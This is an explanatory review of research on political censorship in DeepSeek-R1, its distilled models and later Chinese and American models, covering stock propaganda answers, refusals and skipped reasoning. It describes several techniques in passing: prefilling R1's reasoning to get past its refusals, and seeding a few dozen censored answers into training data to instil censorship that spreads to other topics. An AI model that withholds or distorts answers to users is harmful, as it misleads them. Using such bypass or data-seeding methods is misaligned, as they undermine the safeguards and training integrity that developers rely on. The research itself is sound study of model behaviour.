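# R1dacted: a study of political censorship in DeepSeek-R1 and the models distilled from it

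## What the study asked and how it built its prompts

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Users soon noticed that it would not discuss certain subjects that the Chinese government treats as sensitive. In *R1dacted: Investigating Local Censorship in DeepSeek's R1 Language Model*, six researchers asked whether R1 censors Chinese political topics even when run outside DeepSeek's own service. Ali Naseh, Jaechul Roh and Amir Houmansadr work at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Harsh Chaudhari and Alina Oprea at Northeastern University. Mingshi Wu belongs to GFW Report, a group that studies the Great Firewall, China's state internet filtering system. They posted the paper as a preprint on 19 May 2025, and Naseh's website still listed it as one in February 2026.

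Early press reports concerned DeepSeek's app and website. In late January, when the app led the download chart of Apple's App Store, Fortune (2025) wrote that anyone who used either to look up topics sensitive in China would be disappointed. But a company that runs a chat service can add filters that check what users type and cut off answers as they appear. DeepSeek has such filters. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the paper that describes the model, reports that R1 is safer with a "risk control system" than without one. A refusal in the app may therefore come from a filter, even if the model itself could answer.

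Because R1 is an open-weight model, researchers can separate the effects of its training from those of DeepSeek's filters. DeepSeek published the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so in practice this means companies and laboratories. The download does not include DeepSeek's filters. If a downloaded copy still withholds answers, and its host has added no filter, the cause is the training.

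That training had several stages. A base model first learned from web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. Further training, called post-training, then shaped how it answered users. For this, DeepSeek used example answers, some from the data used to train its earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of answer that score well. One score came from a safety model that DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under its guidelines. Any of these stages could have taught R1 to avoid a political topic. Naseh and colleagues could not say which stage did, because they tested only finished models.

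R1 is also a reasoning model, which means it works through a question in writing before giving its final answer. It shows the user these reasoning tokens between a pair of tags. R1 usually skips them when it censors, so their absence serves as a clue in the study. DeepSeek also published six smaller models made by distillation, which means training a "student" model on answers written by a larger "teacher". The study tested these too and found almost no censorship in them. It also tested R1-1776, a version of R1 that the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove the censorship.

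### What Chinese rules require

DeepSeek had a legal reason to build in such behaviour. In July 2023, several Chinese ministries and agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Article 4 requires those who provide or use these services to uphold "core socialist values". The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a copy of R1 running on a university's machines in Massachusetts.

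The detailed rules are in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which was issued by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and was in force when R1 came out. Companies assess themselves against these rules when they file a service with the authorities. The document lists 31 risks, and the first group is content that violates socialist core values, including inciting subversion of state power, harming the image of the state, and undermining national unity. Terrorism and pornography are in the same group, so the document does not separate material that developers everywhere block from material that is sensitive only in Chinese politics.

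A company has to pass three kinds of test:

- On at least 1,000 questions from a general bank, at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks.
- On at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, it must refuse at least 95%.
- On at least 300 questions that the model should answer, it may refuse no more than 5%. These cover, among other things, China's system, history and "heroic martyrs".

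A model that passes all three has to answer at least some questions about Chinese history and institutions, and its answers must not harm the image of the state. A stock answer in official language would meet both requirements. This may be why R1 gives such answers far more often than it refuses, although TC260 does not prescribe them.

Two further clauses give developers a reason to build the behaviour into the model's parameters. One applies the test of generated content to the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a filter added afterwards does not help a company pass. The other requires a Chinese company that builds a service on somebody else's model to choose one on file with the authorities. The committee's document later became the basis of the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025),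 a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, with a DeepSeek company among its drafters. The standard keeps the list of risks and the 90% threshold, but it came too late to have shaped the January 2025 version of R1.

### Global and local censorship

Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Naseh and colleagues use "global censorship" for refusals shared by models from all the compared developers, such as refusing to help build a weapon. "Local censorship" means that a model withholds or distorts answers that comparable models from other developers give. This definition depends only on comparing models, not on what any government demands or on a judgment about which subjects a model should discuss.

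The study compared R1 with two OpenAI models, o3-mini-high and GPT-4o, and with Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. It counted a question as locally censored if R1 censored it and all three of the other models answered it. It left out questions that fell between its definitions, such as those that R1 and only one of the other models refused.

*R1dacted* also sorts censored responses by form. A Type 1 response has no reasoning, only a stock answer that repeats official Chinese positions. Webster prints a typical one in *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*. It includes the line "Taiwan has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times" and continues with the Communist Party's policy on reunification, without addressing the request. A Type 2 response also has no reasoning, but it contains an explicit refusal. For example, a question about Tiananmen Square, where troops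 killed hundreds of pro-democracy protesters in 1989, can draw the reply "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question", plus a line about being a helpful and harmless assistant. In the final set of prompts, 97.3% of R1's responses are Type 1 and 2.7% are Type 2.

In a Type 3 response, which the paper also calls a "special case", the model produces reasoning but still refuses or gives a stock answer. The reasoning may be unrelated to the question. When the team asked a distilled model how questions about Tiananmen Square affect "virtual citizen credits", the model used its reasoning section to introduce itself as DeepSeek-R1 and recommend the official documentation, then refused to answer.

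It is uncertain why R1 skips its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that during training the safety score applied to the whole response, including the reasoning, while the helpfulness score applied only to the final part. R1 may have learned to leave its reasoning empty because an empty section cannot lose points for its content, but this is a guess.

For most of the later tests, GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, classified answers as censored or uncensored. The team instructed it to flag explicit refusals and formulaic paragraphs that do not substantively answer the question, but not partial answers, factual errors or disclaimers. These criteria are narrower than the definition of local censorship, which includes distortion. A fluent account of the 1989 protests that left out the killings would probably count as uncensored. The study is therefore much better at detecting refusals and formulaic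 paragraphs than slanted answers.

### Why an existing set would not do

Ian Webster, an engineer at Promptfoo, which makes software for testing language models, had already published a collection of sensitive questions about China shortly after R1's release. He wrote seed questions and added machine-generated ones, for about 20 per topic. He then sent them to R1 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies that host models. He counted every answer without reasoning as censored, which came to about 85% of them. He thought most of the other questions were not specific enough to China. OpenRouter can send requests to different hosts, so his test alone does not show whether the stock answers came from R1's parameters or from something outside the model.

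Naseh and colleagues say this set has 1,156 prompts. Webster uses that number in his title but says the whole set has 1,360, and Promptfoo's copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, also has 1,360. Since 1,156 is 85% of 1,360, it is almost certainly the number of prompts that R1 censored.

R1dacted also ran the 1,156 prompts on o3-mini-high, which censored about 83% of them as well. Many of the prompts are requests for something harmful. The Taiwan answer quoted above, for instance, was R1's response to a request for ways to bypass local media restrictions and broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei. A refusal alone doesn't show whether R1 is censoring Chinese politics or is just reluctant, like most models, to help people get around the rules. R1 and o3-mini-high differed on only about 200 prompts, which is far too few for a study of censorship across dozens of topics.

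### From deleted articles to 10,030 questions

The team built its own set of prompts and took the topics from material that Chinese censors delete. China Digital Times, a US-based news site, keeps an archive of articles that have disappeared from the Chinese internet. The team used 1,965 of these articles to draw up 96 categories and subcategories. They include events such as the Tiananmen protests and people such as Xi Jinping and the Dalai Lama. Some are quite specific, such as one that covers smog and the case of Lei Yang, a man who died in police custody in Beijing in 2016.

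GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions on these topics. To find questions from real people, the authors searched two collections of about 85 million posts each, one from Reddit and one from Twitter. Hardly any of the posts were about Chinese politics, so the authors put them through a long series of filters.

Suppose a Reddit user wrote "Why can't people in China talk about what happened at Tiananmen in 1989?" and added a link to a news story. The team first filters by length, keeping Reddit entries of 5 to 300 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and tweets of 5 to 90, so this entry passes. It also contains a keyword from the list of topics. A post about a restaurant called Tiananmen would contain that keyword too, so GPT-4o checks whether the entry concerns China. GPT-4o then checks that the entry is in English, is a question, and is clearly worded. "Never forget Tiananmen" would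 fail because it isn't a question. The team next removes duplicates and near-duplicates, keeping one version of each question. Finally, it deletes the link and files the question under the Tiananmen protests.

The last two tests matter most. The team first puts the question to o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, and excludes it if any of them gives a censored answer. Suppose all three explain the crackdown and the ban on discussing it. The team then puts the question to R1, which skips its reasoning and replies with a paragraph about stability under the Party's leadership, so the question is added to the set. If R1 had also explained the crackdown, the team would have discarded the question.

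If the user had instead asked how to get banned leaflets into Tiananmen Square without the police noticing, one of the American models might well have refused. The study would then have dropped the question, even if R1's own objection to it was purely political.

The final set has 10,030 English questions, of which 45.1% come from Reddit, 44.6% from Twitter and 10.3% from GPT-4o. About one Reddit entry in 19,000 was kept, but this ratio doesn't measure censorship, because the great majority must have been removed for being off topic. The share of GPT-4o's questions that were kept is more informative. About 1,030 are in the final set, and if there were 1,164 before the last two tests, then nearly nine in ten were questions that the American models answered and R1 did not. However, the topics were chosen for their sensitivity, and GPT-4o was unlikely to write many questions that it would itself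 refuse.

Nine-tenths of the prompts' wording comes from users of two sites that China blocks. People who were mostly outside China supplied the questions, on topics that Chinese censors had in effect chosen. The appendix includes the main instructions for the model that wrote test questions and for the one that judged answers. Another team could use these to build a similar set of prompts, but not an identical one.

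### Consequences of the selection

"Local" has a meaning only relative to the comparison models, and here all three are American and two come from the same company. If American developers also avoid a subject, R1's refusal to discuss it cannot count as local censorship, whatever R1's reasons. With the roles reversed, the same procedure would label an American model's refusals local censorship wherever R1 answered. Because the label marks only a difference between developers, evidence of Chinese political control has to come from the content of the answers, where the stock phrases about Taiwan and the Party are strong evidence.

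*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tests a model for censorship without comparing it to other models. It starts from 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half of them based on censored tweets, and uses GPT-4o to extract the underlying topic from each. The model being tested then receives both the original prompt and the extracted topic. Refusing the original may be ordinary caution about what the user wants to do, but refusing the topic counts as censorship. The results depend heavily on the extraction, because if GPT-4o leaves in a harmful element, the method can mistake an ordinary refusal for a political one. The method also scores each response only as refusal or compliance, and R1's stock answers fit neither category very well. Since R1 gives stock answers more often than it refuses, the comparison with other models in R1dacted probably suits it better.

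The other consequence is that the set cannot show how often a person who asks R1 about Chinese food, history or politics will run into censorship. R1 censors 100% of the English set because R1dacted kept only prompts that R1 had censored. If R1 censored 100 of 1,000 everyday questions about China, all of which the American models answer, the procedure would yield 100 prompts and a censorship rate of 100%. If R1 censored only 10, it would yield 10 prompts and the same rate. Even for the prompts in the set, 100% may slightly overstate how often R1 would censor them again, since a model's answers can vary between runs and the set may include questions that R1 censors only some of the time.

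The set suits comparisons that keep the prompts fixed and change something else, such as the language or the model. To measure censorship rates by topic, the authors had GPT-4.1 write another 2,880 questions, 30 for each category, and included all of R1's answers in the count, whether or not they were censored.

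## What DeepSeek-R1 censors, by topic, language and task

R1 censored nearly all of the 2,880 balanced questions. It censored all 30 questions in 66 of the 96 categories, and more than 90% of them in 86. Naseh and colleagues report the lowest rates for the Dalai Lama (76.67%), smog and the Lei Yang case (73.33% each), and the Great Leap Forward (66.67%), Mao Zedong's industrial campaign of 1958 to 1962, which led to a famine that killed tens of millions. These figures imply an overall rate between 96% and 98%.

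This rate is a real measurement, unlike the main set's 100%, but it covers only direct English questions about topics that Chinese censors have targeted. GPT-4.1 was also told that the topics were politically sensitive, which may have made its questions more pointed than those of ordinary users.

Each category has only 30 questions, so chance could easily produce a gap as small as the one between the Dalai Lama (23 questions censored) and the Great Leap Forward (20). Censoring 20 of 30 questions is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 80%. The paper does not explain why R1 censored these categories less often. This is a guess, but R1's training may have left more room to discuss the Great Leap Forward because the Communist Party has officially called it a mistake.

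Explicit refusals (Type 2) made up 2.7% of R1's responses in the main set. They were most common for questions written by GPT-4o (7.8%), followed by those from Reddit (3.3%) and Twitter (1.0%). GPT-4o's questions were also much shorter, averaging about 21 tokens, compared with 55 for Reddit and 40 for Twitter. Perhaps R1 refuses more often when a question contains little besides the sensitive topic.

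Other researchers have reported much lower rates, partly because they counted different things. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 political questions, and DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of them in Chinese. They identified refusals by phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot" in short answers, so they would have missed most of R1's stock paragraphs. They also rated about 22% of DeepSeek's responses completely inaccurate.

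A second discrepancy is harder to explain. R1 almost always skipped its reasoning in *R1dacted*, but it reasoned about nearly every topic in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025). That study took 646 topics from the same archive of deleted articles and asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each, using DeepSeek's API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model. Only 12 topics (1.9%) drew an error or a blank reply. For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning contained keywords from the topic but the final answer contained none. The discrepancy might be related to the topics, many of which were milder, such as public health and the economy, or to the prompt, "please comment on this social issue", which is an instruction rather than a question.

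### English, Chinese, Korean and Farsi

GPT-4o translated the 10,030 questions into three other languages. R1 censored 99.57% of them in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. Nearly all the censored responses were stock answers.

The English rate is 100% because the team kept only questions that R1 censors in English. Suppose R1 censors 60 of 100 questions in English and 90 in Chinese, with 59 censored in both. The team would keep the 60 and report 100% for English and 98% for Chinese, although R1 censors far more of the original 100 in Chinese. The results therefore cannot show whether R1 censors more in English than in another language. The comparison among Chinese, Korean and Farsi is fairer, since the team used none of the three to select questions.

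Other evidence suggests that Chinese-language users get more restricted answers. Pan and Xu found that both Chinese and foreign models refused more often in Chinese than in English. But China Media Project's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem* found that Qwen, Alibaba's model, answered a question about foreign opinion of China more openly in Chinese and Danish than in English.

It is also unclear how well the study measured censorship outside English. The printed instructions GPT-4.1 used to classify answers describe both the question and the answer as English. The paper describes translating the prompts but not the answers, so either the team translated the answers without reporting it, or GPT-4.1 judged Chinese, Korean and Farsi text under instructions written for English. GPT-4.1 can read all three languages, so the results are probably not far off. But the paper reports no human check of GPT-4.1's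 judgments, and if the model missed more stock answers in Farsi than in Chinese, part of the difference between the two languages would be measurement error. Pan and Xu took more care, having GPT-4o translate English answers into Chinese and people check a 5% sample.

Even allowing for some error, R1 clearly gives stock answers in Farsi, which probably made up little of its training data, so it seems to respond to the subject of a question and not just to particular English or Chinese words. Naseh and colleagues suggest that the rates reflect how much attention each language received in training, but they did not test this.

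### Summaries and translations

The team also asked R1 to summarize or translate the 1,965 deleted articles and 55 English Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. They found no censorship in either task, and concluded that direct questions are more likely to trigger it than such instructions.

This matters to anyone who uses R1 to process documents, but the test had two limits. GPT-4o translated the Chinese articles into English, so R1 never received the original text. The paper also does not explain how the authors checked the output for censorship. They could easily have missed a summary that left out the most sensitive sentence, though a refusal or a paragraph of slogans would have been obvious.

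A later test by the evaluation company Vals AI, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), found that some models insert official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China into ordinary tasks. One of them was an OpenAI image model.

### DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B

Naseh and colleagues tested two other Chinese models on the same 10,030 prompts. DeepSeek-V3 gave 1,296 stock answers (12.92%) and 48 refusals (0.48%). Most of the refusals were about Tiananmen Square. QwQ-32B, a smaller reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 prompts, also mostly about Tiananmen.

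In one of those 13 cases, QwQ mentioned the protests, the declaration of martial law and the deaths in its reasoning. It then wrote that it could not discuss politically sensitive topics, and its final answer was a refusal.

Both comparisons somewhat understate how much V3 and QwQ censor relative to R1, because the question set leaves out any question that they censor and R1 answers. For QwQ, the paper also counts only clear refusals, while nearly all of R1's censorship consists of stock answers. Still, QwQ's 13 refusals are far fewer than R1's roughly 275 censored responses. Chinese rules applied to the makers of both models, so the rules alone do not determine how much a downloadable model censors.

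QwQ was much stricter on Alibaba's website than in the downloaded version, but *R1dacted* gives no figures. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied the filters on five Chinese chat services in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by decrypting the traffic between the services and a browser in March 2025. DeepSeek's service blocked 28 of 80 test questions in English (35%) and 30 in simplified Chinese (38%). It blocked some before the model answered, and for others it let the model write most of an answer, then replaced the text with a notice. It replaced answers to "Who is the leader of China?" this way, probably because they contained Xi Jinping's name.

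Fortune saw the same thing with R1 in January 2025, when the app displayed paragraphs about human rights violations against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, then replaced them with a standard message. In that case the model had answered the question and the filter censored the answer.

### Is the censorship in the downloaded model?

*R1dacted* presents R1's behaviour as a property of the model itself, which persists when someone runs it privately. This claim depends on where the team ran R1, but the paper names neither a host nor any hardware for it. The paper does say that V3 ran on Microsoft's cloud service Azure, R1-1776 on Perplexity's API, and the distilled models on one to four A100 processors. R1 must have run on something other than those A100s, because four of them have at most 320 gigabytes of memory and R1's 671 billion parameters need about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. If the team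 used DeepSeek's own API, a filter could have affected the results.

But a filter is unlikely to explain most of the refusals. When the researchers supplied the opening words of R1's reasoning, the model answered 97.86% of the same prompts. A filter that screened questions or answers should have blocked many of those too. It should also have reacted to some of the 1,965 deleted articles. Perplexity ran its own copy of R1 and still thought it necessary to retrain the model.

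The main evidence on the other side comes from an audit in June 2026. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to eight systems. These included R1 on DeepSeek's own service and R1 on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. They compared the answers in two ways:

- A program converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The score was its average distance from the other systems' answers to the same question.
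- A model judge rated each answer on a scale from factual to openly censored. The score was the median difference from the other systems.

DeepSeek's own R1 differed significantly from the rest on both measures, but the AWS copy did not. On 100 questions about American politics, the two versions of R1 were almost indistinguishable.

If the stock answers come from R1's parameters, the AWS copy should produce them too. The second measure could have missed some, because a median stays at zero when fewer than half of the answers differ. But the first measure uses an average, which should have picked up many stock paragraphs. The two copies may also have been different versions, since DeepSeek moved its own services to a stricter update of R1 in May 2025.

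A third possibility, which would reconcile the two studies, is that the software on AWS starts R1's reasoning section automatically. The success of the supplied opening words shows that R1 usually answers once it has begun to reason, so the same parameters would then produce far fewer stock answers. Neither study tested this. The tendency to censor is probably in R1's parameters, but how often it appears seems to depend on how the host runs the model. Researchers would have to run one downloaded copy under several settings to settle the matter.

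### Deliberate training or censored data?

A developer could train a model to avoid a topic, or the model could learn to avoid it from text that censors and state media had already shaped. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) calls the second effect "censorship bias".

The best evidence for the second route comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for passages that matched articles written or promoted by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

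They then trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, further on such articles. After training on 6,400 articles scripted by the government, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news and ordinary web text had weaker effects. The commercial models they tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, also described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Training data can make a model favour the Chinese government without the company that built it intending this.

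But Waight and colleagues did not test DeepSeek, and they measured favourable tone, not refusals or skipped reasoning. Pan and Xu looked for evidence of causes other than data. If Chinese-language data were the main cause, a model's answers should depend heavily on the language of the question. Language did make a difference, but a much smaller one than whether the model was Chinese or foreign. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so it did not come simply from weaker technology or different customers. ChatGLM, a Chinese model released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, refused only 10% of the questions in Chinese, less than the three later Chinese models. Pan and Xu warn that their study does not prove that regulation caused the censorship, and that ChatGLM's academic origins may explain its low rate.

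For DeepSeek, the most useful comparison is between models built on the same base. SpeechMap, a non-profit project that tests what AI models will discuss, asked several of them 50 questions on sensitive Chinese topics. According to China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, V3 gave complete answers to 52% of the questions in Chinese, and the original R1 to 30%. R1-0528, the update of 28 May 2025, completely answered only one question (2%). Because all three share a base model, that model's training data cannot explain the decline. The later training must have changed, unless DeepSeek's filters affected the test.

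The form of R1's answers is also evidence that the censorship came from post-training. R1 may have picked up its phrases about Taiwan from state newspapers, but those newspapers don't print apologies from an AI assistant, and a model can't learn from them when to leave its reasoning empty, so R1 learned both behaviours in post-training. We still don't know whether DeepSeek's staff wrote examples for particular political topics or the behaviour followed from a general safety score.

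### Was R1 the first?

There was at least one case of local censorship built into a model before R1, although Naseh and colleagues write that R1 was, to their knowledge, the first in a model itself and not just in a web service. In June 2024, Leonard Lin published *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* on Hugging Face, about an openly licensed model from Alibaba. He wrote that Chinese models "invariably" lost a point on the Tiananmen massacre question in his personal tests. Willison (2024), in *9th June 2024*, an entry on his link blog, described Qwen 2 as trained with government-enforced censorship in mind and very sensitive to prompt wording.

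Lin's analysis took a weekend, while *R1dacted* used thousands of prompts. The paper is more plausibly the first large study of such censorship in an open-weight model than the first report of it.

### Later models

DeepSeek's models have become stricter since the study, at least in Chinese. In SpeechMap's test, R1-0528 answered most questions in Chinese with official positions, but in English it was slightly more open than the original R1. The model also began giving stock answers on subjects outside China. When China Media Project asked about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University, R1-0528 answered in detail in English, but in Chinese it replied that China does not comment on the internal affairs of the United States.

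*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in July 2026 by asking them to write social media posts based on 50 uncontroversial political claims and 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the 1989 protests. A post counted as compliant if it kept the claim at full strength or made it stronger.

| Model | Developer's country | Uncontroversial claims | Claims critical of China |
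|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 70% | 83% |

These were writing tasks, so DeepSeek's newer models censor more than answers to direct questions. The figures combine the effects of training and filters, which Quelle and colleagues could not separate. For Kimi K3, the developer's own API blocked 55 of the 200 prompts that used claims critical of China.

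GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, treats such claims much as American models do. In October 2026, Ozerov also found wide variation. He scored answers to hundreds of political questions by how much they agreed with official Chinese positions or praised the government. The original R1 scored higher than every newer model on his chart. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused but more often endorsed the official position. However, when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "yes" and cited the United Nations.

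American models also avoid some criticism of China. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for political material about leaders in ten countries. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reported for Fortune that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced all five protest flyers requested about Donald Trump and none of the five about Xi Jinping. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did the same, and one of its refusals included the explanation that criticizing leaders could be illegal in China.

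## Whether the distilled models inherit the censorship

Few people have the hardware to run R1 itself, but many more can run the six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from it. These models also interest companies that want to train their own models on a Chinese model's answers, because they can be tested to see whether political censorship carries over. Naseh and colleagues found very little censorship in the six models, although they could easily instil it in a model of their own. Other researchers found much more in one of the six.

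### DeepSeek's six students

DeepSeek started from four open-weight models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion. It trained them on about 800,000 samples curated with R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that the distilled models learned by imitating R1's outputs, without reinforcement learning. The safety score used in training R1 was therefore never applied to them directly. Any censorship in them could come only from the training samples or from the original models.

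The team put all 10,030 prompts to each student.

| Student | No reasoning, then a stock answer or refusal (Types 1 and 2) | Reasoning, then a stock answer or refusal (Type 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.01% | 0.25% | 0.26% |
| Qwen 7B | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.29% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.01% | 0.28% | 0.29% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.30% |
| Llama 8B | 0.00% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Llama 70B | 0.00% | 0.15% | 0.15% |

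These percentages represent 15 to 30 prompts per model. Most of the Type 3 cases were about the Tiananmen massacre. The distilled models differ by only a handful of prompts, which probably means nothing.

Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that some censored answers slipped into the 800,000 samples. The wording of the refusals supports this. The student that refused the question about Tiananmen and "virtual citizen credits" introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1, then used exactly the same two sentences as R1. It can hardly have learned that introduction from Alibaba's or Meta's training. There cannot have been many such samples, though, or the students would censor more. Perhaps few were included because DeepSeek was selecting data to teach reasoning, and R1's censored answers usually contain none.

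Some of the refusals may also predate the distillation. The paper does not test for this by comparing each student with its base model. Qwen2.5, one of the base models, comes from a Chinese company under the same rules as DeepSeek. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* reports that Llama 3.1, the base of the 8-billion-parameter student, refuses some political prompts that show hardly any malicious intent.

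*Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) also found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 was much closer to American models than to R1. The distilled model scored about 0.79 on how well its answers kept to the topic, compared with 0.80 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 0.74 for OpenAI's o1, and 0.60 for R1.

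### Teaching a model to censor Taiwan

To test whether distillation can pass on censorship, Naseh and colleagues trained several copies of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on a published set of 1,000 reasoning examples. For each copy, they mixed in a different number of R1's stock answers about Taiwan, up to 30. Each copy was trained for five passes through its data. They then asked each one 200 other questions about Taiwan and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers.

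With 30 additions, which made up 2.9% of the training data, the model censored 191 of the 200 questions (95.5%). The team also tried three ways of choosing ten additions:

- Ten stock answers picked at random gave a censorship rate of 82%.
- Ten stock answers chosen to cover different aspects of Taiwan gave 84.5%.
- Ten copies of the same refusal, attached to different questions, gave 98.5%.

The first two differ by only five questions out of 200, so the difference is no evidence that variety helps. The advantage of the uniform refusal is too large to be chance. R1dacted suggests that a fixed sentence is easier for a model to memorize. Part of the advantage may come from the judge, since a fixed refusal is easier to recognize than a stock answer that partly addresses the question.

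The censorship spread beyond Taiwan. The team asked the same models 200 questions from ten other sensitive categories, and models trained on more Taiwan answers censored more of these questions, though the effect was weaker than on Taiwan. The models also increasingly answered questions about biology, chemistry and physics without reasoning first. Those answers were not necessarily wrong, but the models had evidently learned to skip their reasoning in general. The 1,000 reasoning examples probably included few open answers about Chinese politics, so the models could learn little from them about where the censorship should end. A developer who wanted to confine it to Taiwan could add such answers, but the team did not try this.

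A model that censors would be less attractive if it also became worse at other work. The authors report that performance was largely unaffected, and their three benchmarks mostly bear this out:

- AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. The model trained without any censored answers solved five, and the others solved between three and seven. Differences this small say very little.
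- On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the models with censored answers in their training did as well as the one without, or up to four points better.
- On MATH 500, which has 500 mathematics problems, all six models with censored answers did worse than the one without, by 1.8 to 4.6 points.

The MATH 500 results could reflect a small but real drop in math performance. But all six comparisons use the same reference model, and if that model scored well by chance, the other six would all look worse. The team would have needed to train several models on each mixture to tell whether the drop is real.

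The experiment shows that censorship can pass through distillation when the training data contain examples of it. It also suggests that DeepSeek's own data contained few such examples. If their share of the data matters most, DeepSeek would have needed about 23,000 censored answers among its 800,000 samples to match the 30 added in the experiment. If the absolute number matters more, far fewer would have been enough.

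*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026), which tested how 17 models answer ten questions about Taiwan's status, cited *R1dacted* as evidence that R1's censorship "transfers to models distilled from it". That describes the models in *R1dacted*'s Taiwan experiment, whose training data the team had deliberately seeded, but not the distilled models that DeepSeek released. Those models answered at least 99.7% of the prompts without a refusal or stock answer that the team could detect.

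Ko's own results raise a doubt about the experiment. Qwen 2.5 72B, a larger relative of the model that Naseh and colleagues trained, passed only two of the ten questions in English and three in Chinese. To pass, an answer had to avoid official Chinese phrases and acknowledge that Taiwan governs itself. If the 7-billion-parameter version has the same leanings, the added answers may have mainly strengthened an existing tendency, and a Llama model might need more than 30 of them.

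### A conflicting result for the 70-billion-parameter student

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested the largest of the six distilled models, which is built on Llama-3.3-70B and which they call DeepSeek-R1-70B. Their method gets a model to list topics it avoids, then checks each topic with separate requests. The model refused requests in all eleven of their categories of politically sensitive Chinese subjects, including human rights, protests, COVID-19, and Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang. The original Llama model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused none of these categories.

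The refusals therefore came from the distillation, not from Llama. Yet this model had the lowest censorship rate of the distilled models in *R1dacted*, at about 15 of 10,030 prompts.

Part of the conflict comes from what the two teams counted. Rager and colleagues searched for any topics the model refused and did not measure how often it refused typical questions. For each topic, the model wrote roughly six requests and then had to answer them. The topic counted as refused if the model declined to write or answer at least half. They then grouped the refused topics into broad categories, so a category could count because of a few narrow topics, and a model could refuse something in all eleven categories while still answering most questions in each.

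The wording of the questions may also matter. Most of the prompts in *R1dacted* came from social media users, whereas in the other study the model being tested wrote the requests, on topics it had listed as forbidden. But *R1dacted* also includes about 1,030 short questions from GPT-4o. If the distilled model had refused even a tenth of those, it would have censored about 100 prompts, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

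A more promising explanation is the prompt template. Before a question reaches a model, software surrounds it with markers that show where the user's text ends and the model's answer begins. Some templates also open the reasoning section, as the software on AWS may have done for R1. Naseh and colleagues do not say which template they used for the distilled models.

The form of the refusals suggests that the two teams' set-ups did differ in this way. Rager and colleagues examined 300 responses, half of them refusals, and the model had skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals. In *R1dacted*, the same distilled model never refused or gave a stock answer without reasoning first. If the template made it start reasoning, the test would have suppressed the behaviour it was meant to detect.

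Skipping the reasoning section seems to make a refusal more likely, but it does not cause one on its own. When Rager and colleagues forced the section to stay empty on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only three, including one about types of tea. It also skipped its reasoning in some short, ordinary answers and in longer ones that followed official Chinese positions.

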